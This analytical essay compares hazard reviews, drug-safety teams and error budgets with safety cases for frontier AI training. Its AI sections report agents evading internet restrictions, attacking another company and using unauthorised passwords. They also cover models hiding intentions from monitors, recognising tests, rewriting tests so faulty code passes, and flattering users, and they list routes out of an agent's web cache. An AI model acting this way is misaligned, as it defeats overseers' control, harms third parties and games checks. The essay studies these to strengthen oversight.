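The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standard *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires employers to analyse the hazards of processes that involve large quantities of listed dangerous chemicals. It is meant to prevent catastrophic releases or limit their consequences. HAZOP is one of several methods employers may use for the analysis.

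According to the Louisiana Law Blog, the team that carries out a process hazard analysis must have expertise in engineering and process operations, and must include someone with experience of the specific process and someone who knows the method of analysis. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a matching rule. As reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Process hazard analysis*, it also requires the team to look for gaps between the codes engineers followed when they built the plant and the current codes.

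The OSHA standard also requires employers to compile written safety information about the process before the analysis starts, consult employees and their representatives on how to conduct it, and let them see the results. Employers must resolve the team's recommendations and document how they did so. The operator who knows about the sticking valve therefore has a legal claim to be heard. But the employer chooses which operator joins the team and decides what to do about the valve, so a plant with a weak safety group can comply with the rule and change little.

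### How these reviews go wrong

Many reviews come too late to change the basic design. A HAZOP needs detailed drawings, and by the time those exist, the company has often already ordered the vessels. A team that finds the reactor too large can add alarms but can rarely make it smaller. Aircraft makers partly avoid this problem because they can list an aircraft's functions before they have drawings, and revise the list while the design is still easy to change.

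The method is also tiring, and tired people fill in the form mechanically. A plant with 120 sections, four quantities to check (flow, pressure, temperature and level) and five guide words yields 2,400 questions, which take 120 hours at three minutes each. By the third week, the notes may list "operator responds to alarm" as the protection in row after row, although one operator cannot respond to forty alarms at once. The operator is then a shared cause of failure, like the aircraft's power supply, and nobody notices because each row looks reasonable by itself.

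Looking at one section and one deviation at a time also hides interactions. If one crew takes a cooling pump out of service while another runs a cleaning cycle, the combination may be unsafe even if each job is safe on its own. Aviation had a similar problem when it put more functions into shared electronics. In 1998 a working group warned the FAA that techniques suited to simple equipment might not cover highly integrated systems. The FAA and manufacturers responded with stricter checks on the development process and, where necessary, analysis of the whole aircraft.

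Numbers can hide a weak analysis too. A designer who must show a failure probability of one in a billion can get that figure by assuming that redundant channels fail independently, and the calculation will look more rigorous than an admission that the probability is unknown. The FAA says that its probability figures should supplement engineering judgement and never replace it. A manager can test an analysis more simply by asking what it changed in the design, and when.

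### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases in AI training

A safety case uses the results of a hazard analysis to make what *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI extended the idea to training, before deployment, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

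In such a run, a model attempts tasks, a program called a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Training can therefore reward cheating if cheating scores well, and the model may be able to do damage while it learns. Shortly before the statement, an OpenAI agent in training had used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October.

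OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubted that developers could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Its initial guidelines are still quite specific. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include manual review of training data, graders that penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and tamper-proof records of agents' actions. Graders should not be given a model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model that lost points for what it wrote there could learn to hide its intentions. A safety researcher can set that rule, but only the people who built the grader know what input it receives.

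According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI wants the leaders who run training, such as the head of a research group or the vice president of research, to be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, with both counting in their performance reviews. In aviation, the manufacturer similarly has to make the safety case. OpenAI's proposal would also give the training team a personal reason to ask safety staff for help early.

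Several senior leaders, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would challenge the case, and each could veto the run. OpenAI also wants staff to record dissent through pre-mortems, in which they imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, so that the power is not held at one level of management. His objection is a good one, because two of the three people named run research and the head of safety reports through the research organisation. Compared with an OSHA hazard review, the guidelines guarantee a place for the equivalent of the plant manager, but the equivalent of the operator takes part only through the pre-mortem.

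The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. By 18 November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. Its internal Safety Advisory Group "may", rather than must, review these decisions. Under the 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, the group only makes recommendations on safeguards. The company's leadership can reject them, and a board committee oversees the result.

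The clearest published example of what such a case would have to prove comes from an outside assessment meant to complement it. Apollo Research agreed to examine four claims at OpenAI, which thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that no model has tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence could contradict each of these claims, which makes them more useful than a general assurance that the model is safe.

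### Steps that have no AI equivalent yet

An aircraft team starts from a list of the aircraft's functions, but a general-purpose model has no such list, so its developers discover many failures by running it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company paused access and built new tests from what it had seen. Aviation engineers also learn from operation, but they expect analysis on paper to find the catastrophic failures before the aircraft is in service. thezvi has a related worry about OpenAI's guidelines, that listing the remaining risks may protect people only from the risks on the list.

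AI developers have something like severity classes. OpenAI rates models as "High" or "Critical" when they cross capability thresholds, and requires safeguards to match. Unlike the FAA's classes, which describe how a failure would affect people, these ratings describe what a model can do. A model below every threshold could still cause a severe failure, such as deleting a hospital's records.

No AI developer has published a counterpart to the one-in-a-billion limit. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic wrote that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system, but they offered only sketches of the argument. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later proposed that companies should have to prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες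 ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, they favoured basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Such a limit would trigger closer scrutiny of a model without defining how much risk is acceptable.

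Developers have no overall limit to divide among subsystems, and they have not shown that their safeguards fail independently. OpenAI relies on several layers, including sandboxes (sealed computing environments), monitoring and the model's own alignment, and expects the others to help if one fails. As in the two-channel argument, β matters here. If a model learned to recognise when it is being tested and stopped writing its plans in its visible reasoning, the alignment tests and the monitor would both weaken for the same reason. OpenAI does address one shared cause by asking developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress.

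Verification is further along. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment, and outsiders have checked the result. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems around the time training resumed. No industry guideline like ARP4761A defines how much of this testing is enough. The AI Security Institute said in October that it wanted to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, but was not seeking to impose requirements.

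A HAZOP needs no probabilities, so a developer could hold one on a training run now. The group could start with the internet cache, a store of saved web pages that agents read in place of the live internet. For the guide word "more", they would ask whether the cache ever fetches a page it has not saved. For "reverse", they would ask whether information can flow outwards, since the web address an agent requests can contain a message. For "other than", they would ask whether an agent could use the cache's login to reach a different service. The engineer who runs the cache knows whether it forwards requests for missing pages, and the safety researcher knows what agents have tried in earlier runs, so both need to be at the meeting before the run begins.

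## Putting safety scientists on the product team: drug development

Drug companies keep designers and safety staff together for years, while a hazard analysis brings them together for only a few weeks. From the choice of a disease mechanism to the last clinical trial, the chemists and biologists trying to make a drug work share a project team with toxicologists and with safety physicians, who look for side effects in patients.

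*National Institutes of Health Blueprint Neurotherapeutics Network* describes how such teams worked in an American government programme for brain drugs. They typically met every two weeks and changed the scientific plan as results came in. Once or twice a year, a formal review determined whether the project would continue. The programme's managers expected half the projects to fail at each stage. Everyone on a team like this knows that most projects fail, so a toxicologist who brings bad news isn't accusing anyone of incompetence.

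A project's safety scientist usually belongs to a department that serves many projects. At AstraZeneca, the research organisation for cancer and the one for most other diseases share a department of safety scientists. AstraZeneca (2021), a company brochure, says the department influences the design of molecules, the choice among them and the doses used in trials. A separate chief medical office is responsible for patient safety across the company, so AstraZeneca has safety staff both on the projects and outside them.

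### What the safety members decide

The team starts with a target, usually a protein that the drug will block or activate. The biologists want the protein with the strongest link to the disease, and the toxicologist asks what else that protein does in the body. A protein that helps a tumour grow may also help renew the lining of the gut. She may advise the team to drop that target, or to continue only if the drug can reach the tumour and mostly miss the gut.

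Chemists then make hundreds or thousands of related compounds, and safety scientists test the promising ones against proteins the drug is not supposed to touch. AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis and Pfizer defined a panel of 44 such proteins in 2012, according to *Decoding GPCR signaling in living cells to advance early therapeutic discovery*. One of them is a histamine receptor, and a compound that activates it may lower the patient's blood pressure. If a compound activates it, the chemists can alter the part of the molecule responsible and test it again.

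AstraZeneca's lung-cancer drug osimertinib came out of this kind of work. Older drugs blocked a mutant growth receptor in the tumour, but they also blocked the normal receptor in the skin and gut, causing rashes and diarrhoea. The chemists looked for a compound that would bind the mutant forms much more tightly than the normal one. Patients can therefore take enough osimertinib to control the tumour with less damage elsewhere. It also works against a mutation that makes tumours resistant to the older drugs.

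A safety finding can also change what the team is trying to make. *Concept and application of the probability of pharmacological success (PoPS)* describes an anonymised case in which a team had to choose between two compounds for a neurodegenerative disease. Genetic evidence linked the disease to excessive activity of the compounds' target in the brain, but similar drugs had damaged animals' lungs and kidneys when they blocked more than 90% of the target's activity outside the brain. The team therefore defined success as returning the target's activity to normal in the brain while preserving enough of it in other organs. Without the animal results, the more powerful blocker might have looked like the better drug.

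The toxicologist works out a starting dose before the first trial in people. Suppose dogs tolerate 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day without harm, and rats tolerate 50. American guidance from 2005 adjusts for body size by dividing the dog figure by 1.8 and the rat figure by 6.2, which gives about 5.6 and 8.1 milligrams per kilogram for a person. She normally takes the lower figure and divides it by at least 10, so a 60-kilogram volunteer starts at about 33 milligrams.

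This method failed badly in London in 2006. Six healthy men received an antibody called TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated, and all six suffered organ failure, because human immune cells responded to it in a way that the monkeys' cells did not. European regulators now expect companies with high-risk drugs to also estimate the smallest dose likely to have any effect in a person. The biologists who study the drug's target are best placed to make that estimate, so the safety calculation depends on the people trying to make the drug work.

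In later trials, the safety physician decides which blood tests patients need, who is too frail to take part and which results should lead to a lower dose. In many large trials, a data monitoring committee of outside experts also reviews the results as they come in. According to *A Structured Benefit-Risk Assessment Operating Model for Investigational Medicinal Products*, AstraZeneca's teams weigh benefits against risks in a standard format, and use the result to decide whether to invest further and to check early that later trials will collect the right data. If two patients in a small trial show signs of liver damage, for example, the physician can add liver tests to the large trial before it starts.

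### What AstraZeneca found in its failed projects

AstraZeneca had toxicologists in the 2000s, as every large drug company did, and its record was still poor. Its scientists reviewed the small-molecule projects the company had run from 2005 to 2010 and published the results in 2014. BioPharma Dive, a trade publication, reports the share of compounds that passed each phase of human trials:

| Phase | AstraZeneca, 2005–2010 | Industry |
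|---|---|---|
| Phase I: first tests in people, mainly for safety | 59% | 48% |
| Phase II: smaller trials in patients, for signs of benefit | 15% | 29% |
| Phase III: large trials to confirm benefit and safety | 60% | 67% |

Multiplied together, these rates mean that about 5 of every 100 compounds that entered human trials completed Phase III, compared with about 9 for the industry. AstraZeneca had a higher success rate than its rivals only in Phase I, which was a bad sign because its teams were letting through compounds that others would have stopped.

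BioPharma Dive reports that safety was the main reason for failure in more than half of the cases, and accounted for 62% of failures in Phase I. Safety made up a smaller share of later failures. *Phase II and Phase III attrition rates 2011-2012* attributes 28% of 105 failures across the industry between Phase II and the application for approval to safety, and 56% to lack of efficacy. The safety figure includes drugs whose effective dose was too close to the harmful one. *Failure of investigational drugs in late-stage clinical development* (2016) attributes 17% of failures to safety among drugs that entered the final trials between 1998 and 2008. The samples differ, but the decline is what one would expect if teams remove many unsafe compounds early.

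*At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) reports that AstraZeneca had judged its teams by how many compounds they had in testing. Teams therefore gained by promoting any compound that met the minimum standard, and by adding back-ups that were only slight variations on the first. In one project, seven back-ups failed because of the same toxicology finding.

A toxicologist on such a team could raise a concern, but her colleagues' targets rewarded them for moving on. Changing who attends the meetings doesn't solve this. An AI developer that judged its research groups by the number of models they released would have the same problem, even with a safety researcher in every group.

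### The 5R framework

In 2011 AstraZeneca revised its research strategy around five questions, known as the 5R framework:

- **Right target:** is there strong evidence linking the target to the disease?
- **Right tissue:** does enough of the drug reach the intended tissue and have the right effect there?
- **Right safety:** has the team established safety as far as it can, in laboratory systems that imitate human biology, before starting trials?
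- **Right patient:** which patients will benefit most?
- **Right commercial potential:** does the drug offer something distinctive to enough patients who need it?

The company's scientists added a sixth factor, the right culture, meaning one that rewards people for finding out the truth about a compound. Krol reports that teams now had to explain how they expected the drug to affect the disease, and that the company cut the number of projects in early development.

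The safety question is easier to answer when the team has good answers to the other questions. If a drug goes mainly to the diseased tissue, less of it reaches the rest of the body. If a test identifies the patients who will respond, the other patients avoid side effects from a drug that wouldn't have helped them. The chemists and biologists working on those questions therefore do some of the toxicologist's work.

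AstraZeneca measures success by the share of candidate drugs that get from nomination, before human trials, to the end of Phase III. By its published figures, that share rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. Endpoints News' *AstraZeneca's outgoing R&D chief Mene Pangalos reflects on a 14-year R&D turnaround* reports that the industry average fell from 6% to 4% between the two periods.

A higher figure of 23% also circulates. *Big Pharma Productivity Frameworks* (2022), a LinkedIn post, compares it with an industry average of 14%, but doesn't say which years the 23% covers. An industry average is unlikely to have risen from 4% to 14% so quickly. The 14% looks more like the share of drugs approved after entering human trials, which leaves out compounds that fail earlier. 19% is the safer figure to quote until the period and definition behind the 23% are known.

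Even the rise from 4% to 19% calls for caution. AstraZeneca employees who held its shares wrote both papers. A success rate based on fewer projects is also less stable. Few drugs get from nomination to the end of Phase III in five years, so the 19% presumably combines the pass rates of different compounds at different stages, including some the company chose before the reform.

The company was also changing other things. AstraZeneca's brochure says that the share of its drugs in development using precision medicine, which matches drugs to the patients most likely to benefit, had risen from 10% in 2009 to 90%. *Six decades of evidence* lists further changes, including better models of how drugs move through the body and wider use of human tissue in the laboratory. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) objects that the data cover conventional drugs aimed at well-established targets, and that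 unfamiliar biology would be a harder test. According to the LinkedIn post, Pfizer, which used a different framework, reported that the share of its drugs reaching approval from the first human trial had risen from 2% in 2010 to 21% in 2020.

The papers therefore don't show how much a toxicologist on the team adds. They better support a narrower claim, that AstraZeneca's targets had encouraged teams to advance weak compounds, because this was embarrassing for the company's own scientists to report. But Krol notes that the 2014 paper appeared while AstraZeneca was resisting a takeover by Pfizer, and that the paper's account of better practice since 2011 could help the company argue that Pfizer was offering too little.

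### Vioxx and the drug regulator

AstraZeneca's measure stops at the end of Phase III, but a drug that passes that point can still do great harm. The American company Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999 as an arthritis painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs. A trial of about 8,000 patients, published in 2000, confirmed this advantage. However, 0.4% of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart, not because Vioxx damaged it.

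In September 2004, Merck withdrew Vioxx after a trial found that patients taking it had about twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes of those taking a placebo. The difference emerged after 18 months of treatment. David Graham, a safety researcher at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

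Patients and doctors could easily have missed this harm. A difference of 0.3 percentage points is about one extra heart attack for every 330 patients over nine months, the typical follow-up in the first trial. A doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would probably not have seen one, and if she had, she might well have blamed the patient's age. The pain relief, however, was obvious. Vioxx was a commercial success for five years, with annual sales of about $2.5 billion by 2003.

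Graham told a Senate committee in November 2004 that his managers had pressed him to change his conclusions about Vioxx. He also objected that the FDA's Office of New Drugs both approved medicines and decided what to do about evidence of harm that appeared later, while his own Office of Drug Safety could only advise. Staff who acted on his warnings might have to admit that their own approval had been a mistake. FDA managers disputed his account and criticised his research.

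Two reviews in 2006 supported at least part of his complaint about the structure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the safety office's role in decisions was unclear. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, recommended that a safety officer join the review team for every new drug, and that the two offices share authority equally over safety actions after approval.

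A 2007 law allowed the FDA to order companies to run further safety studies and change their labels. The agency then began Safety First, a programme meant to give the safety of drugs already on sale as much attention as the review of new ones. In 2009 its new-drug and safety offices signed an agreement on how to handle serious safety problems jointly and settle disagreements. The offices were still not fully equal, and the Government Accountability Office reported that year that the transfer of authority to the safety office was incomplete.

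### Why an unsafe drug usually fails

A chemist on a drug project has a selfish reason to listen to the toxicologist. If the compound damages the liver, the regulator will probably refuse it and she will lose years of work, so she benefits from finding out early. The LinkedIn post gives figures from Chorus, a unit of the drug company Eli Lilly that runs small, cheap tests. Its projects that ended because of toxicology results lasted a median of 331 days, compared with 886 days for those that ended after a trial of whether the drug helped patients.

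This works because medicines have some features that other products may lack. The person who takes the drug is usually the one it harms, doctors look for the harm, and an official outside the company can refuse the drug. Vioxx shows how much depends on doctors looking for the harm, because a company has little reason to act on a harm that nobody notices. Even so, companies withdraw only a low single-digit percentage of approved drugs for safety reasons, according to *Decoding GPCR signaling in living cells*.

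### Whether AI meets the same condition

Some AI safety work has improved products even more obviously than the search for osimertinib did. The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the safety technique that made ChatGPT useful to the public. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that people preferred answers from a model trained with this technique to answers from the original GPT-3. The preferred model had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while GPT-3 had 175 billion, more than 100 times as many.

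A capability researcher would have wanted that result even if she didn't care about safety. Dean Ball cited human feedback in Hyperdimensional as work that serves both safety and capability, but he still counted automated red-teaming as clearly safety work.

The overlap makes progress on safety difficult to measure. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined each model's results on general capability tests into a single score. They found that models with higher scores also did better on many of the tests researchers use to measure safety, including tests of truthfulness and moral judgement. A company could therefore report safety progress after training a larger model, without any special effort on safety. More capable models did worse on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, where a low score counts as safe.

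If a truthfulness test's results are correlated with general capability, the test may measure a harm that shrinks as models improve. Capability staff would then already be working on that harm and need little persuading. But the test may mostly measure how much the model knows. A model can know the right answer and still give a false one to please the user or get a higher score, and a test that asks only factual questions would miss this. The researchers recommended that safety work aim for improvements that do not come with general capability. This is sensible advice for a separate safety team, but a company that followed it everywhere could undervalue work like human feedback.

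Evidence from 2025 suggests that users can also prefer the less safe product. In April, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it days later. Like the FDA's safety office in 2004, the expert testers could comment on the product but did not decide whether to release it, and OpenAI relied on the favourable results.

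In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The paper's experiments were short and relied partly on what people said they intended to do, but they suggest that flattery can harm users while raising a product's ratings. A team that trains a model on user approval would therefore be rewarded for making it more flattering.

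Other harms fall on people who never bought the product. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim was another company. A customer who gets help with a dangerous pathogen has received what he asked for. User complaints would not have warned the developer in time in either case.

The condition does hold for a growing class of failures. A programming model that rewrites a test so that its faulty code passes is both unsafe and bad at its job. Customers who give an agent a task lasting several hours will not want one that ignores instructions, because they cannot watch each step. As people delegate more, more misaligned behaviour should show up as a defect that the product team wants to fix. The optimists therefore have a better argument than they had in 2024, when most people used chatbots one question at a time. The argument weakens when misconduct helps the agent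 finish the task, as when it uses a password it was not supposed to have, and the customer sees only a good result.

Managers can assign safety researchers according to whether their work supports the training team's goals. Researchers working on cheating in programming tasks can sit with the team and share its goals, much as toxicologists do in drug development. Those working on flattery, dangerous knowledge or harm to third parties also need to know the model well, but their work will often conflict with the team's measures of success. They need the standing that the FDA's safety reviewers lacked as evidence about Vioxx came in, including as much say in the decision as the people who want to release the product.

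## Agreeing release rules in advance: software reliability and security

A safety researcher with a say in a release can still lose the argument to a more senior or more persuasive colleague. Google has tried to settle one argument of this kind before the launch meeting by having the developers who write its online services and the engineers who keep them running agree on how much failure will stop new releases.

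### The error budget

Google calls the second group site reliability engineers and their work site reliability engineering (SRE). Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded the group, told Murphy in *In Conversation* that SRE is what happens when a company asks a software engineer to design an operations team. Reliability engineers respond when a service breaks, plan its capacity, and write software to automate repetitive work.

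Google judges developers largely on how quickly they release new features, and reliability engineers on whether the service keeps working. These goals conflict because new code can break the service. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a sample policy based on Google's practice, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes. Developers know how well they tested a release, and reliability engineers know how the service behaves under real traffic. Google's *Embracing Risk* warns that without an agreed measure, the balance between release speed and reliability may only reflect which group negotiates better.

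Google sets a service's reliability target below 100% because users don't notice perfect reliability. Someone whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell whether the service behind it works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time. The gap between the target and 100% is the error budget, the amount of failure the service is allowed in a period before new releases stop.

Suppose the target is 99.9% availability over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes. The service may then be down for 43.2 minutes. A bad release that takes it down for 30 minutes uses 69% of this budget and leaves 13.2 minutes. If a second outage lasts 15 minutes, the budget is gone, and developers can release only urgent fixes until the next period starts. With a 99.99% target, the budget would be 4.3 minutes, and the first outage alone would be almost seven times that.

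Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because its services rarely fail everywhere at once. This rewards developers for being careful. If they try the bad release on 1% of users first, 30 minutes of failure uses up the equivalent of 0.3 minutes, less than 1% of the budget.

Treynor Sloss said that developers also began to police each other, which he had not expected. A developer with a launch next week does not want another team's poorly tested feature to use up the error budget, so she asks the manager of both teams to require more testing. Reliability engineers no longer have to guess how risky a feature is. The rule also lets a team with plenty of budget left release faster. Google treats its reliability targets as both a minimum and a maximum, because engineers who make a service more reliable than its users need could have been improving it in other ways.

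### Who sets, measures and enforces it

Product managers set the reliability target, because it depends on what users will accept for the price. After Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower target than its business software because YouTube was still changing fast. A monitoring system measures reliability, so neither group measures its own results. Reliability engineers enforce the target, and Google acknowledges that this works only if they have the authority to stop a launch. In Thurgood's policy, disputes about the calculation go to the chief technology officer.

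Reliability engineers can also hand work back. Google limits operational work, such as answering alerts, to half of their time. According to O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, the company sends any excess to the developers until the load falls. Treynor Sloss said he uses reliability engineers' freedom to change teams as a threat. If a service is miserable to run, he lets them leave, and when too few remain, the developers have to run it themselves. The threat works because reliability engineers are scarce and have good careers elsewhere in the company. Google checks that their promotion rates match those of other engineers.

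Sometimes a handover means that the relationship has failed. Google's *SRE Engagement Model* describes two reliability teams that supported an important data-processing system for a decade. The developers began building a replacement while the reliability engineers looked after the old system, and communication broke down. Google disbanded both teams and gave the developers control of everything. The developers understood the old system's internals better and could fix faults faster, but they had to learn to operate it in a hurry.

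AI safety staff could not easily copy this threat. Developers who have to take back a badly built service answer its alerts themselves, so they suffer for their own mistakes. But if safety researchers walked away from a badly trained model, much of the harm would fall on its users and other people.

### Ways round the rule

A team can evade an error budget most easily by changing its reliability target. Google lets a team that is struggling to launch features loosen its target, which is reasonable if users would be content with less reliability. But Treynor Sloss insists that you "can't change your mind now" if you are already below the target. A company can follow both pieces of advice by allowing changes only between budget periods.

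AI developers face the same temptation with their safety thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguard requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly, which makes the change easier to criticise but doesn't prevent it.

Teams can also argue about how to classify errors and changes. Thurgood's policy lets developers continue feature work if a company-wide network problem or another team's service caused the outage, which gives them a reason to blame others. Someone may also record errors in a category that doesn't use up the budget, so the policy requires reliability work if counting those errors would have taken the service below its target. The policy also exempts urgent fixes from the freeze, and a developer might be tempted to label a feature as one.

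The budget period matters too. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* describes a budget that resets each month, so a team that exhausts it on the 29th may wait only a day or two to release again. Thurgood's policy covers the previous four weeks, so a bad outage counts for 28 days whenever it happens.

Managers may also decline to impose the freeze. Google (2018) calls it a last resort and suggests alternatives, such as an agreed shift of staff time from features to reliability. An alternative may be better for users in a particular case, but if managers choose one every time, developers will stop expecting a freeze. Most of this evidence comes from Google's own staff, who explain why the rule should work but provide little data on how much it helps.

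### Microsoft stops work on Windows

Microsoft had no agreed numerical threshold for pausing development in 2001, when the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through its software. That winter, the team of one to two thousand people building a component called the Common Language Runtime paused everything except security work before shipping it. Bill Gates then made security a company-wide priority in a January 2002 memo.

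Windows came next. Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, described the effort to Stevenson in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. In the last week of January, Microsoft taught 8,500 people to write secure code. From 1 February until about the end of March, everyone who contributed to Windows worked only on security, and individual developers had to sign off every file. Directions on Microsoft (2002), an independent publication, also reported the halt in new code. Other teams, including the Office and SQL Server database teams, later had similar halts of one to two months each.

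Someone on a security mailing list asked who was checking the plans to fix insecure code, since the people who had written the code were now writing the plans. Howard (2002), a security specialist at Microsoft, replied that his group had reviewed every plan.

About two years later, the company's leaders approved a permanent version, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. It became mandatory for software that connected to the internet, handled personal information or ran in organisations. Children's games that ran on a single computer were exempt. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) explains how the SDL divided the work.

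At the start of a project, the product team asks the central security team for an adviser, known at Microsoft as a "security buddy". The adviser stays until release, reviews the plans, and warns the product team's managers if the security work is falling behind.

During design, the engineers who build each component carry out threat modelling. They list what the component must protect and every way an outsider could reach it, estimate how likely each attack is, and choose defences. For a program that opens pictures sent by email, they might realise that a deliberately damaged picture could make the program run an attacker's code. Testers would then feed the program thousands of damaged pictures. The method resembles using guide words in a chemical plant's HAZOP, except that an attacker causes the deviations on purpose. Microsoft's security team considered threat modelling the most valuable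 part of the process, though this was a shared opinion and not a measured result.

Two to six months before the software is finished, the central team conducts a final security review. It interviews the product team and tests whether the software withstands attacks that have recently worked on similar products. It also re-examines bugs that the product team first recorded as security problems and later decided were harmless, which helps catch the kind of relabelling that can undermine an error budget. If reviewers find many flaws, the product team is supposed to return to the earlier stage that missed them, because fixing only the flaws found in the review would leave others like them.

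The lifecycle also lets a team set its own release conditions. For instance, a team updating heavily attacked software could decide not to ship the new version until a set period has passed without outsiders reporting a vulnerability in it.

### The counts before and after

Microsoft published these figures in early 2004. They count security bulletins, the notices that accompany fixes for newly discovered flaws.

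| Software | Before | After | Period compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 | First 320 days after each release |
| SQL Server 2000 | 13 | 3 | 15 months before and after a security-focused update |
| Exchange 2000, an email server | 7 | 1 | 21 months before and after a similar update |

The Windows figures include only bulletins rated "critical" or "important". *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) gives 62 for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003 but doesn't state the period. The drop between the two versions is 78% by the first count and 61% by the second. Both drops are large, but the difference between them is a reason not to quote either as the effect of the lifecycle.

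A bulletin can cover several flaws, so fewer bulletins may not mean proportionally fewer flaws. The counts also depend on how hard outsiders look for flaws. SQL Server had been on sale for more than two years when its update came out, so outsiders may already have found the easiest ones. Microsoft had no formal severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, and rated that product's bulletins afterwards. Lipner and Howard themselves wrote that it was too early for conclusive claims.

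Windows Server 2003 also had more features switched off by default, which gave attackers fewer ways in. This was part of what the security staff had asked for, and it probably protected customers, but the counts can't separate its effect from that of better-written code.

The early gains did not guarantee that security would stay a priority. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft-hosted email accounts belonging to senior American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

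### Failures that do not fit a budget

An error budget suits failures that are frequent, reversible and easy to count. Google contrasts two faults in an app that stores contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers can fix the fault while the service keeps running. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, they should take the whole service down, because the disclosure can't be undone.

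Treynor Sloss, who invented error budgets, has since narrowed his claim for them. In a 2024 article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, he and a colleague, Tim Falzone, wrote that error budgets had worked well for simple web services, but that privacy breaches and data loss need "error budgets of zero". They now also use a form of hazard analysis to look for dangerous interactions between parts that are each working correctly.

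One of their examples shows that an unspent budget can fail to warn of a coming outage. An automatic system at Google trimmed the computing resources of services that seemed to have more than they needed. In 2021 it received a wrong reading for a critical service and scheduled a cut to far below what the service was using. The system held the cut for several weeks so that someone could object, but it never notified anyone. During those weeks, monitoring the service's failures would not have revealed the problem. When the cut took effect, it caused a major outage.

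### How many clean trials are enough

AI developers worry about rare failures, such as an agent taking an unauthorised action. Suppose a developer gives an agent n test tasks and it takes no unauthorised actions. If the true probability of an unauthorised action is p per task, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n.

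A thousand clean tasks therefore show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. If customers gave the agent 10 million tasks a day, it could still take up to 30,000 unauthorised actions a day. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, and even then the agent could take up to ten unauthorised actions a day. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 4.7 million trials. AI developers depend on such tests because they can't yet calculate a model's failure rate from its parts, as aircraft engineers do for aircraft.

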